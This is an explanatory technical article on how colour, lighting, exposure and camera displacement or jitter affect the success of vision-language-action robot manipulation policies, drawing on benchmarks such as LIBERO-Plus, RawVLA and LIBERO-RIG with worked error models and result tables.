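# Occlusion, camera jitter and colour change as stress tests for robot manipulation policies

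## From camera image to robot action: what a visual shift changes

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to connect pictures with text, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The better policies complete more than 90% of episodes on standard simulated tests, but many of them fail when someone moves the camera, changes the light or covers part of the view, even though the task is the same. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera viewpoint or the arm's starting pose.

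A visual shift is a change in the camera images, relative to training, that leaves the task and its correct solution the same. Researchers use such shifts as stress tests. What a test measures depends on how the robot turns images into movement.

### One control cycle

Each cycle begins with pictures from a scene camera, which views the workspace from a fixed spot. Many robots also have a wrist camera near the gripper, which gives a close view of the object during a grasp. An encoder divides each picture into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. The instruction becomes a sequence of tokens. Some policies also take in proprioception, the robot's own readings of its joint angles or hand position. A large transformer network processes these inputs together and outputs an action, often a small change in the position and orientation of the hand plus a command to the gripper. The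 arm moves, and the cycle repeats with new pictures.

Four policies come up repeatedly in work on robustness:

- OpenVLA, which *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. Its input is a single scene-camera image and the instruction. It has no memory of earlier frames, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes, and it outputs one action at a time.
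- OpenVLA-OFT is the same model with a different fine-tuning recipe, from Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. It can add a wrist image and the robot's state, and it predicts several actions at once.
- π0, from Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, takes two or three images, the instruction and the joint angles, and predicts 50 actions at once.
- π0.5, which *π0.5* (2025) describes, first generates a short subtask as text ("pick up the plate") and then the actions for that subtask. It uses the wrist and forward cameras for the movements and receives the robot's configuration as text tokens.

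An action chunk is a sequence of actions predicted together. Policies use chunks partly for speed. The original OpenVLA manages about four actions per second on a data-centre GPU, and Kim and colleagues reached 26 times that rate by predicting eight actions at once. Success rates also rose. However, the robot takes in no new images while it executes a chunk, which engineers call open-loop execution. In a closed loop, the policy sees the results of its own actions. OpenVLA-OFT executes all eight actions before it takes in another image. On a real two-armed robot, it executes 25 actions at 25 per second, so it goes a full second without a new image. π0 executes only part of its 50-action chunk and replans every 0.5 or 0.8 seconds, depending on the robot. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) calls this interval the "open-loop blind spot".

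The effect of a corrupted frame in a stress test depends on when it occurs. The policy uses only the frames it plans from, so corrupting one of these affects everything the arm does until the next plan, while corrupting a frame between plans has no effect.

### The formal setup

Let s be the full state of the world at one moment, that is, the pose of the arm and of every object. The policy does not observe s directly. It receives an image o = O(s), where O represents the cameras and the lighting, and draws an action a from the distribution π(a | o, ℓ), where ℓ is the instruction. Physics then determines the next state from s and a. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) both build on it.

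A visual stress test inserts one extra function, the perturbation δ, between camera and policy:

π(a | o, ℓ) becomes π(a | δ(o), ℓ)

The physics, the instruction and the success criterion stay the same, so any loss of success must come through the actions. The notation does not quite cover a moved camera, because a new viewpoint can reveal surfaces that were not in the old image and that no function of that image can supply. In that case the experimenter replaces O with a different camera function O′. Anyone can apply δ to recorded frames, but O′ requires a simulator or a real camera.

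These tests all assume that the correct action depends on the state and the instruction, so changing only the image does not change the correct action. Guo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and train the policy to give the same actions for clean and perturbed inputs. The assumption clearly holds when a lamp is dimmed. It also holds when the camera moves, because the commands specify the arm's motion relative to the robot rather than the image.

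This premise can fail, however. Suppose that the bowl is on the left in state s and on the right in state s′, and a mask covers both places, so that δ(O(s)) = δ(O(s′)). Each state still has its own correct action, but a policy that reads only this image cannot tell which one applies, so a failure here is due to the mask. The premise can also fail under a colour change if the instruction identifies the target by colour, as it does for a bowl in the real-robot trials in *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A real object placed in front of the target changes s itself, and the arm may have to reach around it.

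### Recoding, relocating and removing information

Xie and colleagues sort visual perturbations by mechanism into signal distortion, spatial displacement and information loss. These correspond to colour change, camera jitter and occlusion, and it is useful to think about each in terms of what happens to the information the policy needs.

A photometric shift changes pixel values (colour, brightness, contrast, noise) but leaves everything in the same place in the image. If a brightness change turns each pixel value p into αp + β, anyone who knows α and β can recover the original image exactly. This fails at the extremes, where bright regions saturate to white and lose their detail.

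A geometric shift changes where objects appear in the image but leaves them as sharp and visible as before. For example, a policy might learn to reach 10 cm to the left whenever a bowl appears at a certain spot in the image. After the camera turns, a bowl at that spot in the image is at a different place on the table, but the policy may still reach 10 cm to the left. A check of image quality would not detect the shift because the image looks undamaged.

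Occlusion removes part of the visual evidence, either with a mask drawn on the image or with a real object in the scene. To make up for the loss, the policy needs a second camera, proprioception or stored earlier frames, none of which OpenVLA uses.

The families overlap. Shifting an image sideways moves most of its content but also pushes a strip out of the frame. Dense fog is classed as photometric but can hide an object completely. Xie and colleagues count cropping as geometric, though it also removes the margins. When a mixed shift like these lowers success, its family alone does not show which mechanism was responsible.

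### Camera displacement, camera jitter and colour jitter

Two quite different perturbations share the word "jitter", and a third is easy to mix up with one of them.

Camera displacement is a fixed shift in camera position or angle that lasts the whole episode, as when someone knocks a tripod before the robot starts. Camera jitter is a change in apparent camera position that varies from frame to frame, as when the mount vibrates. Colour jitter is the usual name for random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and sometimes sharpness or hue. It belongs to the photometric family and does not involve camera movement.

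Papers are not always clear about what they mean by jitter. Fei and colleagues give "jitter" as an example of sensor noise in their main text, but the detailed list in their appendix has motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog and glass blur, and no form of jitter. Guo and colleagues are clearer, listing colour jitter, image rotation and image shift as separate perturbations. But the term "image shift" alone could mean an offset that stays fixed for the episode or one that is redrawn for each frame.

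For a policy that processes one image at a time, a single jittered frame is identical to a single displaced frame. Jitter and displacement differ only over a sequence of frames. Displacement tends to cause consistent errors in successive plans, while jitter can push one plan left and the next one right. If an experiment's description omits the timing, readers can't tell which of the two it tested.

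### How a small error grows

A slightly wrong action rarely makes a task fail by itself, but it can lead to larger errors. Imitation learning trains a policy mostly on states that a competent demonstrator visited, and a small error moves the arm slightly outside that set. The policy is less accurate there, so the next action is worse, and the arm drifts further. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) discusses this as covariate shift, though "compounding error" is a more descriptive name.

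Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of H steps and never recovers from one. A mistake at step t spoils the remaining H − t steps, and summing over all t gives the classic result of roughly εH²/2 spoiled steps. With ε = 0.001 and H = 200, that is 20 steps, compared with 0.2 if the policy recovered immediately each time. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes the H² factor to the inability to get back on track after a mistake.

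Robot actions are continuous, which makes the worst case more severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger in H than its error on the training data. This holds even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof does not cover action chunks or diffusion policies (which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample), and these did better in the paper's simulations.

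In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) directly measured how errors typically grow, rather than how they grow in the worst case. The study took states from 12 simulated tasks, added an error about as large as the policy's usual one to a single action, and tracked how far the disturbed run separated from an undisturbed one. When the remaining actions were replayed blind for 24 steps, the gap showed no clear doubling or halving in 67% to 96% of states, depending on the task and the source of the states. Confident shrinkage occurred in at most 5.5%. Clear growth was much more common over the first eight steps, occurring in 40% to 85% of states, so errors tend to grow fast and then level off. Replanning often removed the clear growth but rarely turned it into shrinkage.

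This suggests that the idea of runaway error is overstated for ordinary small errors, but stress tests are a harder case. Goyal injected one error and let the policy replan from normal observations. Under a visual shift, the policy makes every new plan from an altered image, so the error recurs, and the policy has to detect its drift from that same altered image.

Even without a visual shift, a policy that receives new images may not correct its mistakes. In two-armed trials by Kim and colleagues, a policy called RDT-1B sometimes missed the bowl it was meant to move, then poured ingredients into empty space. In the same trials, π0 tried again after a failed grasp. Black and colleagues included varied, lower-quality demonstrations in π0's pre-training so that it could learn from examples of mistakes and recoveries, but the comparison with RDT-1B does not show that this caused the difference.

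### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Most of the simulated evidence comes from one family of tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built their benchmark to study lifelong learning, that is, whether a robot can pick up new tasks without losing old ones. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control. VLA researchers mostly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten, with a simulated Franka Panda arm:

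- LIBERO-Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, where two identical bowls differ only in their location.
- LIBERO-Object: pick and place a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal: the same objects in the same layout, with a different goal each time.
- LIBERO-Long: ten longer tasks.

The simulator scores each episode as a success or failure by checking logical statements about the scene, such as "the bowl is on the plate". Feng and colleagues follow a common protocol of 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 in total.

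LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants of the same 40 tasks. Fei and colleagues change seven things: camera viewpoint, lighting, background texture, sensor noise, object layout, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Only the first four, which account for 5,418 variants, are visual shifts in the sense used here. Moving the target object or the arm changes the state, and therefore the correct action.

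The camera variants change only the scene camera. They multiply its distance by 1.01 to 2.00, move it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turn it in place by 2° to 10°. The lighting variants change the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows.

How Fei and colleagues selected and graded their test variants affects how to read a score. They began with 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, so the remaining variants are harder than a random sample of the same perturbations. They also grade difficulty from 1 to 5 by how many of four reference models fail on a variant, so "level 4" for a camera change reflects how many of those models failed, not how far the camera rotated.

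LIBERO-Plus has no occlusion category, and none of its camera variants shakes the camera during an episode.

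## Colour, exposure and lighting changes

Photometric shifts are the easiest visual shifts to produce, since most take one line of arithmetic per pixel. They are harder to interpret because a filter on the finished image, a different camera setting or a switched-off lamp can each make an image darker, and a policy may cope with one of these but fail under another.

### Six photometric operators

Let p be a pixel of the finished picture, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and let r be the light that the sensor recorded at that spot in each of the three colours. Six operators cover most tests:

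| Operator | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | p′ = b·p | lightens or darkens every pixel |
| Contrast | p′ = m + c(p − m), where m is the image's average grey level | spreads values away from the average, or pulls them towards it |
| Saturation | p′ = y + s(p − y), where y is the pixel's own grey level | makes colours more vivid; s = 0 gives a greyscale image |
| Hue | h′ = h + Δ (mod 360°) | turns every colour around the colour wheel |
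| Exposure | r′ = 2^e·r, with e in exposure values (EV) | +1 EV doubles the light, −1 EV halves it |
| White point | r′ = (k₁r₁, k₂r₂, k₃r₃) | tints the whole scene, greys included |

Software clips any result below 0 or above 1, so strong settings lose detail for good.

The first four operators act on the finished picture, while exposure and white point act before the camera's image signal processor (ISP) turns the sensor readings into a picture. An ISP brightens shadows, so with a typical display curve, halving the light lowers the pixel values by only about 27%.

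A white-point shift tints grey surfaces, whereas a hue rotation changes only coloured ones. For example, a white-point shift that multiplies the red, green and blue channels by 1.2, 1 and 0.8 turns a grey pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) slightly orange (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). A viewer can therefore use surfaces that ought to be grey to work out the tint of the light after a white-point shift, but not to detect a hue rotation.

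### Filters and lamps

A filter applies the same rule to every pixel, so it can't reproduce the effect of moving a lamp. The light that reaches a surface depends on where the surface is and which way it faces. Moving a lamp brightens one side of a bowl and darkens the other, moves a shadow across the table and shifts the highlight on a metal rim. These changes move some of the edges in the image, even though the objects stay where they were.

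To create the lighting variants of LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues edit the simulator's scene file, and the renderer computes the new shading. One setting is the colour of the light, where (1, 0, 0) is pure red. If that were the only light, a red surface (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a white one (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) would both appear as (0.8, 0, 0), and no policy could tell them apart by colour.

On a real robot, the camera's automatic settings can also offset a lighting change before the image reaches the policy. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four policies, including π0.5 and the compact VLA policy SmolVLA, on a real arm, first at about 520 lux and then at about 45. The task was to put a green ball in a basket. Together, the policies succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The room lost about 3.5 EV of light, but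 the front camera's image lost only about 0.1 EV and the wrist camera's about 0.7 EV. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure, which most likely explains the difference.

The whole system coped with a dark room in these trials, but the policies received hardly any dark images, so the trials don't show that the policies can handle them. Cowling advises locking the exposure at its training setting when testing the policy itself, and comparing image statistics with those of the training recordings. Even the "normal" images from the front camera, taken at the same lux level as the training recordings, were 47% more saturated.

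### The exposure and white-point tests in RawVLA

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, measured how much image processing alone can change success on LIBERO. They took the rendered pictures, undid the usual processing to approximate raw sensor readings, altered one property and processed the result again. The scene and the task stayed the same, and both cameras received the same change. These are the success rates in percent over the four suites for four of their policies:

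| EV | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-OFT | 0 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 17 | 98 | 16 | 17 | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen3-PI | 1 | 2 | 43 | 84 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 87 | 14 | 2 |
| π0 | 47 | 78 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 86 | 52 | 10 |
| π0.5 | 32 | 86 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 34 | 5 |

Each EV step doubles or halves the light, so −3 EV leaves an eighth of it and −6 EV a sixty-fourth. A change of one EV in either direction barely affects three of the four policies, which fail only near the ends of the scale. They also tolerate darkening better than brightening. A darkened image keeps the relative brightness of its parts until few distinct brightness values remain, whereas at +3 EV every reading that was above an eighth of the sensor's maximum is clipped to that maximum.

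The levels in the white-point tests, 0.060 and 0.075, are distances from standard daylight white on a colour chart, and each level covers eight directions. On average, Qwen3-PI and π0.5 kept 97% and π0 kept 92%, while Qwen3-OFT fell to 16%. Direction can matter more than distance. At a distance of 0.060, the success of WM4A-Cosmos, a policy built on a video-prediction model, averaged 57% but ranged from almost zero in the worst direction to 90% in the best. Liu and colleagues describe this as a preference for warm over cool tints.

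The same work includes a benchmark that changes the light inside the simulator and then adds sensor noise, so an EV label also means something different there. In the benchmark's low-light condition, between −4 and −2.5 EV, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of episodes with standard processing, compared with 96% in the filter test at −3 and −4 EV.

Noise probably explains much of that gap. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues darkened the readings by 5 EV, added sensor noise and then restored the brightness. π0.5 succeeded in only 10% of those episodes, compared with 86% when the pictures stayed 5 EV too dark but had no added noise. A test that only darkens pictures can therefore greatly overstate how well a policy works in a dim room.

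Their real-robot trials contrast with Cowling's. With fixed camera processing, π0.5's success rate fell from 76.5% in normal light to 0% in low light, over four tasks with 50 trials each. The pictures were almost black and the arm never started to move. A learned ISP, which adjusts exposure, colour and tone before the picture reaches the unchanged policy, brought the success rate back up to 66.5%.

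### Training or architecture?

At −1 EV, Qwen3-OFT scored 17% and Qwen3-PI scored 97%, which looks like a clean comparison of architectures. Both policies come from StarVLA, an open codebase for building VLA policies. *StarVLA* (2026) describes both as using the same vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-4B), the same LIBERO data and 30,000 training steps. They differ in the action head, the part of the network that outputs movements. The OFT head predicts actions directly by regression, while the PI head uses flow matching, which turns random noise into actions over several steps. On normal images, the *StarVLA* tests gave 96.6% for Qwen3-OFT and 95.7% for Qwen3-PI.

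If the gap were real, the action head and its training objective would be the obvious suspects. But the failures of Qwen3-OFT follow a very odd pattern. Across mild and strong changes of exposure, tint, hue and contrast, its score mostly lands between 14% and 18%. Three comparisons make a genuine sensitivity to colour or light hard to believe:

- With 7 bits per colour channel in the finished picture (128 levels) it succeeds in 98% of episodes, and with 6 bits (64 levels) in 17%, although the difference is barely visible.
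- Rounding the sensor readings to just 3 bits (8 levels) does far more damage to the image, yet success is 93%.
- When the brightness of darkened sensor readings is corrected, it succeeds in 97% of episodes at −6 EV but only 16% at −4 EV, where the image has lost less.

A fault in some of the evaluation runs, such as a mismatched setting, would explain this better than fragility, though this can't be confirmed from the scores alone. The same type of policy also behaves normally on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of two-armed tasks. In its "Easy" version, Qwen3-OFT fell from 89% to 88% at −1 EV, 86% at −4 EV and 29% at −6 EV. So the LIBERO result is not good evidence that regression heads are fragile.

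RoboTwin 2.0 also has a "Hard" version, with randomised lighting, textures and clutter. At +2 EV, Qwen3-OFT reached 83% on Hard and 37% on Easy. At −5 EV the order reversed, with 7% on Hard and 72% on Easy. The Hard and Easy scenes look different, so these gaps can't be attributed to training alone.

A better comparison keeps the network fixed and changes only its training images. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained SmolVLA on LIBERO twice, once on the plain recordings and once with broad random changes to their hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. They then added a spotlight with random settings to the scene. On LIBERO-Spatial, the plain version fell from 81% to 15%, while the augmented version fell from 79% to 77%.

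The simulator rendered shadows and reflections in every test but not during training, which could have contributed to the performance loss. However, the augmentation removed most of that loss without varying shadows, so colour and brightness must account for most of it.

Under the most harmful spotlight settings that Watanabe and colleagues found, the plain version failed every episode, and OpenVLA's success rate fell from 84% to under 2% on the same suite. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how often ordinary lighting causes failure.

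Architecture can also make a policy more tolerant of brightness changes. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an encoder that makes several copies of each image at evenly spaced brightness shifts, processes them with shared filters and keeps the strongest response at each location. A brighter input only reorders the copies, so the output stays the same, though this holds exactly only for uniform shifts that match the spacing and push no pixel past black or white. In every shifted setting, including a real robot under changed light, the resulting policy had the highest success rate of the methods compared. It matched the standard version on normal images.

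The SmolVLA comparison shows that training data can nearly remove colour fragility without any change of architecture, so the fragility is not a fixed property of one kind of network. It is still unclear whether the action head makes a difference.

### When colour identifies the target

The augmented SmolVLA coped well with coloured light, but it did so by learning to ignore colour. When Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to greyscale, the plain version dropped from 81% to 0% on LIBERO-Spatial, while the augmented version scored 80%, about the same as with colour.

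A policy that distinguishes colours poorly loses little on LIBERO, because its tasks, unlike many real instructions, rarely require a choice between objects that differ only in colour. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes trials under uniform blue, red, pink, green and warm-white LED light, in which performance fell particularly on tasks that involved finding specific blocks.

Training for colour invariance rewards a policy for giving the same action whatever the colours are, which conflicts with colour discrimination, where the policy must act differently when the colours of two objects are swapped. If the augmentation turns red into blue in some training images while the instruction still asks for the red ball, the policy learns that the word "red" does not predict which ball to take.

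To measure the cost, Watanabe and colleagues set two tasks on a real arm. In one, the robot put a single red ball into a bin, so colour did not matter. In the other, it had to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape. Automatic exposure and white balance were on throughout, but such corrections apply to the whole frame and cannot undo a coloured spot that covers part of it. These are the success rates for SmolVLA in percent, with 40 trials per condition for the single ball and 80 for the choice:

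| Training | Single ball, normal light | Single ball, worst-case light | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, worst-case light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| Broad augmentation, hue included | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 |

The 48.8% in the middle row is about the success rate expected of a robot that cannot tell the colours apart. It corresponds to 39 successes in 80 trials. In the other trials, the policy took the wrong ball 37 times and failed in some other way 4 times. Without augmentation, it took the wrong ball in only 2 of 80 trials. Testing only on the single-ball task would not have revealed this increase in wrong-colour failures.

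### ChromaGuard

Watanabe and colleagues propose ChromaGuard as a remedy, which is the same augmentation without the hue change. During training, it multiplies saturation by a factor of 0 to 4, brightness by 0.2 to 3, contrast by 0.8 to 1.2 and sharpness by 0.5 to 1.5. In principle, the method trains on the worst combination within these ranges. Searching for it would take too long, so in practice the method draws the settings at random and relies on the wide ranges to include difficult ones.

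The ablation on the red-or-blue task separates the effects of fixed hue and wide ranges. Like the full method, a narrow version kept hue fixed, but it varied saturation only between 0.5 and 1.5 times and brightness between 0.8 and 1.2 times. It reached 82.5% in normal light but 45.0% under the worst-case light, where the full method reached 88.8%. The narrow version had 40 trials per condition rather than 80, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. None of the versions took a wrong-coloured ball in normal light. Fixed hue thus seems to preserve the ability to tell the balls apart, while the wide ranges make the policy tolerate changes in light.

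Varying brightness and sharpness matters more than varying saturation. Success under the worst-case light fell to 60.0% without brightness variation and to 62.5% without sharpness variation. Without saturation variation, it was 87.5%, practically the same as with the full method.

One limit of ChromaGuard is that it varies saturation and brightness, which people also use to tell colours apart. Red and pink, for example, have similar hues and differ mainly in those two properties. On a task with red and pink objects, ChromaGuard succeeded 82.5% of the time in normal light and 72.5% under the worst-case light, where every failure was a wrong-colour grasp. This was still the best result of the three training methods.

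The method also can't supply an ability that the policy lacks. On the red-or-blue task in normal light, π0.5 scored 47.5% without augmentation and only 51.3% with ChromaGuard, where every failure was a wrong-colour grasp. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's pre-training is the cause, though they did not test this. SmolVLA learned to discriminate colours well from the same robot data, while π0.5 barely learned to do so, so colour discrimination depends on more than the choice of fine-tuning augmentation.

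### A hue rotation with no fair score

Suppose a table holds a red cup and a rose-pink cup of the same shape, and the instruction is "pick up the red cup". The red cup's pixels have RGB values of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a hue of 0°, and the pink cup's have values of (0.8, 0.1, 0.45), a hue of 330°. If an experimenter rotates every hue by 30°, the red cup becomes orange, at (0.8, 0.45, 0.1), and the pink cup becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the red cup's original colour.

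The simulator's success check still refers to the original red cup. Assume that grasping always works:

- A policy that reads colours correctly takes the cup that now looks red, and scores 0%.
- A policy that ignores colour and picks a cup at random scores 50%.
- A policy that has memorised where the red cup stands in the recordings scores 100%.

The score ranks the policies in the wrong order. The experimenter could change the success check to the cup that now looks red, but that changes the correct action, so the test is no longer a visual shift. Removing the pink cup doesn't help either, because the image then shows only an orange cup, and staying still is as defensible as picking it up.

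A hue rotation is a fair test only if the instruction can be followed without using colour. This is mostly true of LIBERO, but it also limits what a good score there can show. Liu and colleagues rotated hues in 45° steps around the full colour wheel, with colours 4.5 or 5.5 times as vivid as normal, and π0.5 still succeeded in 96% of episodes. The result is equally consistent with a policy that recognises colours under any tint and one that ignores colour. The red-or-blue trials make the second explanation more likely for π0.5.

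## Displaced cameras and shaking cameras

A policy learns how places in the image correspond to places on the table, and moving the camera makes that mapping wrong. The harm depends on how large the error is and whether it stays the same from one image to the next.

### The hidden camera pose

Objects appear in the image in the camera's coordinates, but most VLA policies output movements in the coordinates of the robot's base. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, explain, the policy has to convert one into the other, and the conversion depends on where the camera stands. If a point has camera coordinates p_c, its base coordinates are

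p_b = R·p_c + τ

where the rotation R and the translation τ describe the camera's pose relative to the base. A movement is the difference between two points, so τ cancels, leaving Δp_b = R·Δp_c.

A standard policy does not receive R or τ as input, but encodes their effect in its weights during training. If every recording comes from the same camera position, R and τ never change, so the policy has no data from which to learn the difference between "left in the image" and "left on the table".

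A new camera pose can therefore cause three errors. The policy may misjudge where the target is. It may move the hand in the wrong direction, because its weights still contain the old R. Its output may also make little sense, because the new view is so unlike the training images. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained π0 from a single viewpoint on RLBench, a simulated benchmark. It succeeded in about 65% of episodes from that viewpoint and in 6% after a 15° camera rotation, although the whole scene was still visible.

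### From pixels to millimetres

Take a camera with a vertical field of view of 45° and a picture 256 pixels high, as in much of the testing by Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*. At a distance of 1 m, the picture covers

2 × 1 m × tan(22.5°) ≈ 0.83 m

from top to bottom, so one pixel corresponds to about 3.2 mm. If the whole image shifts by 5 pixels, a target 1 m away seems to have moved by 16 mm. If the camera turns by 2°, the target seems to move by 1 m × tan(2°) ≈ 35 mm, or about 11 pixels.

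The fingers of the simulated Panda arm open to 79 mm, so an object 60 mm wide leaves less than 10 mm on each side. An error of 16 mm is therefore enough to bring a finger down on top of the object.

The error also depends on how the camera moves. Suppose a policy simply looks up a table position for each image position:

- Turning the camera in place displaces everything in the image by a similar amount. A 2° turn costs about 35 mm wherever the target is.
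- Moving the camera sideways around the workspace, while keeping it aimed at the centre, leaves the centre where it was. To the camera, the scene seems to have rotated the other way, arm included. An object 20 cm from the centre seems to move by 2 × 20 cm × sin(θ/2), which is again 35 mm for a move of θ = 10°.
- Widening the field of view from 45° to 53° shrinks everything towards the centre of the image. The object 20 cm away now seems to be 16.6 cm away, an error of 34 mm.

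For such a policy, a 2° turn is thus as bad as a 10° move around the table. The comparison leaves out changes in appearance, which are greater when the camera moves because it then sees different sides of the objects, and different objects hide others. A turn only rearranges the same view, except at the edges of the image.

### Why shaking can do less harm than a constant offset

The following toy model is an illustration and does not describe any particular policy. Let e be the gripper's distance from the target along one direction. Each time the policy plans, it perceives e plus an image error n, and corrects a fraction K of what it perceives:

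e′ = e − K(e + n)

If the camera has a constant offset, n has the same value in every plan. The corrections stop when e + n = 0, so an offset of 16 mm leaves the gripper 16 mm from the target. Further planning doesn't help, because the measured error is already zero.

Now suppose the camera shakes, so that n is different in every plan, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The errors partly cancel over successive plans. The variance v of e settles where

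v = (1 − K)²v + K²σ²

Solving for v gives a spread of √v = σ√(K/(2 − K)). With K = 0.2 and σ = 16 mm, this is about 5 mm, a third of the error that the constant offset leaves.

For the 60 mm wide object, the gripper stays within its margin about 93% of the time when the error is normally distributed with this spread, but is always outside it with the constant offset.

A small K filters out noise but slows the approach. At K = 0.2, the policy needs 19 plans to bring the gripper from 300 mm away to within 5 mm. OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions per plan, so it can make about 27 plans in the 220 steps that LIBERO-Spatial allows.

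Several things can break the model:

- **Long action chunks.** In the tests by Cui and colleagues, a policy called X-VLA executes 30 actions per plan, which leaves about seven plans in 220 steps. Each plan must then cover most of the remaining distance, so K is close to 1. At K = 1, the spread is the full 16 mm.
- **Slow vibration.** If the camera sways slowly, successive errors are similar and cancel less. With a correlation of ρ between one plan's error and the next, the spread becomes σ√(K/(2 − K) × (1 + ρ(1 − K))/(1 − ρ(1 − K))). For ρ = 0.9 this is 13 mm, close to the result for a constant offset. Fast vibration can have the same effect if it matches the planning rate. A mount that vibrates five times per second completes exactly two cycles in the 0.4 seconds between OpenVLA-OFT's plans, so every plan uses an image from the same point in the cycle.
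- **Blur.** The model assumes sharp images. A real camera that moves during the exposure smears edges, which removes detail as well as shifting it.
- **Precise grasps.** An object 70 mm wide leaves only 4.5 mm on each side of the fingers, and a spread of 5 mm stays within that about 60% of the time. Closing the gripper is also a single decision, so an unlucky image at that moment can ruin a good approach.

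The model also assumes that the policy compares the target's image position with a learned map of the table. A policy could instead measure the gap between the gripper and the target in the same image. A shift of the whole image moves both equally, so the error would cancel whether or not it was constant.

### LIBERO-RIG's camera tests

Cui and colleagues built LIBERO-RIG to test how changes to the robot's hardware affect policies. They kept the LIBERO tasks and changed one of eleven properties ("axes") at a time, each at five severities. Four axes concern the cameras, and the others include table height and several faults that leave the image unchanged. They tested nine policies, with 500 episodes for each combination of suite, axis and severity, and 881,500 episodes in all.

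Each camera change lasts for the whole episode, so these are tests of displacement. The direction varies between episodes. Changes of camera position also bring the camera closer or take it further away, by a factor that rises from 1.05 at the lowest level to 1.6 at the highest. The table lists the severities, with the success rate at level 3 pooled over the eight policies that ran all four suites:

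| Axis | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera orientation: turn in place | 2° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 25° | 59.6% |
| Scene camera position: move around the workspace | 5° | 10° | 20° | 35° | 50° | 44.8% |
| Scene camera field of view: wider or narrower | 2° | 5° | 8° | 12° | 18° | 77.7% |
| Wrist camera mount: twist and slide | 1°, 2 mm | 2°, 5 mm | 4°, 10 mm | 8°, 20 mm | 15°, 30 mm | 89.0% |

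With no change, the same policies succeeded in 93.2% of episodes. Changing the camera position cut success by about half, the largest drop among the eleven axes at this middle severity.

That ranking depends on the choice of levels, however. Level 3 means a 20° move for camera position but only a 10° turn for orientation. Averaging the published results over the four suites allows a comparison at equal angles, here in percent for four of the policies:

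| Policy | No change | 10° turn | 10° move | 20° move | 35° move | 50° move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97 | 93 | 91 | 74 | 59 | 52 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97 | 88 | 90 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 76 | 85 | 56 | 32 | 28 |
| X-VLA | 98 | 20 | 51 | 18 | 2 or less | 2 or less |

At 10°, turning the camera did more harm than moving it for OpenVLA-OFT and especially for X-VLA. The difference was small for π0.5 and for Cosmos Policy, which Kim and co-workers adapted from a video-prediction model. The camera-position result shows that moves of 20° or more, which a new tripod position could easily produce, are a serious problem for most of these policies. Given the 10° comparison, it doesn't show that moving a camera is worse than turning it by the same angle.

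The scores also show that the better models do not simply look up table positions from pixels. LIBERO-RIG divides each turn equally between tilting, panning and rolling the camera, so a 10° turn shifts the apparent position of a target 1 m away by about 14 cm. A lookup policy would miss every time, but π0.5 succeeded in 93% of episodes. It must have used other information, such as the gripper's position in the same image or the view from the wrist camera, which the tests did not displace.

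Cosmos Policy's success, by contrast, fell to 66% after a 20° camera move and stayed there even at 50°. The policy may have stopped relying on the scene camera once the view became too unusual, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

X-VLA is much more sensitive, and its results vary widely between suites. After the camera moved only 5°, its success rate fell from 98% to 38% on LIBERO-Object but stayed at 98% on LIBERO-Goal. Averaged over the five levels of camera displacement, X-VLA succeeded in 29.5% of episodes, MolmoAct in 21.5% and NORA in 11.6%. Output format alone does not explain these results. X-VLA outputs absolute hand positions, which would seem to tie images to places especially closely, yet MolmoAct and NORA did worse while outputting relative movements.

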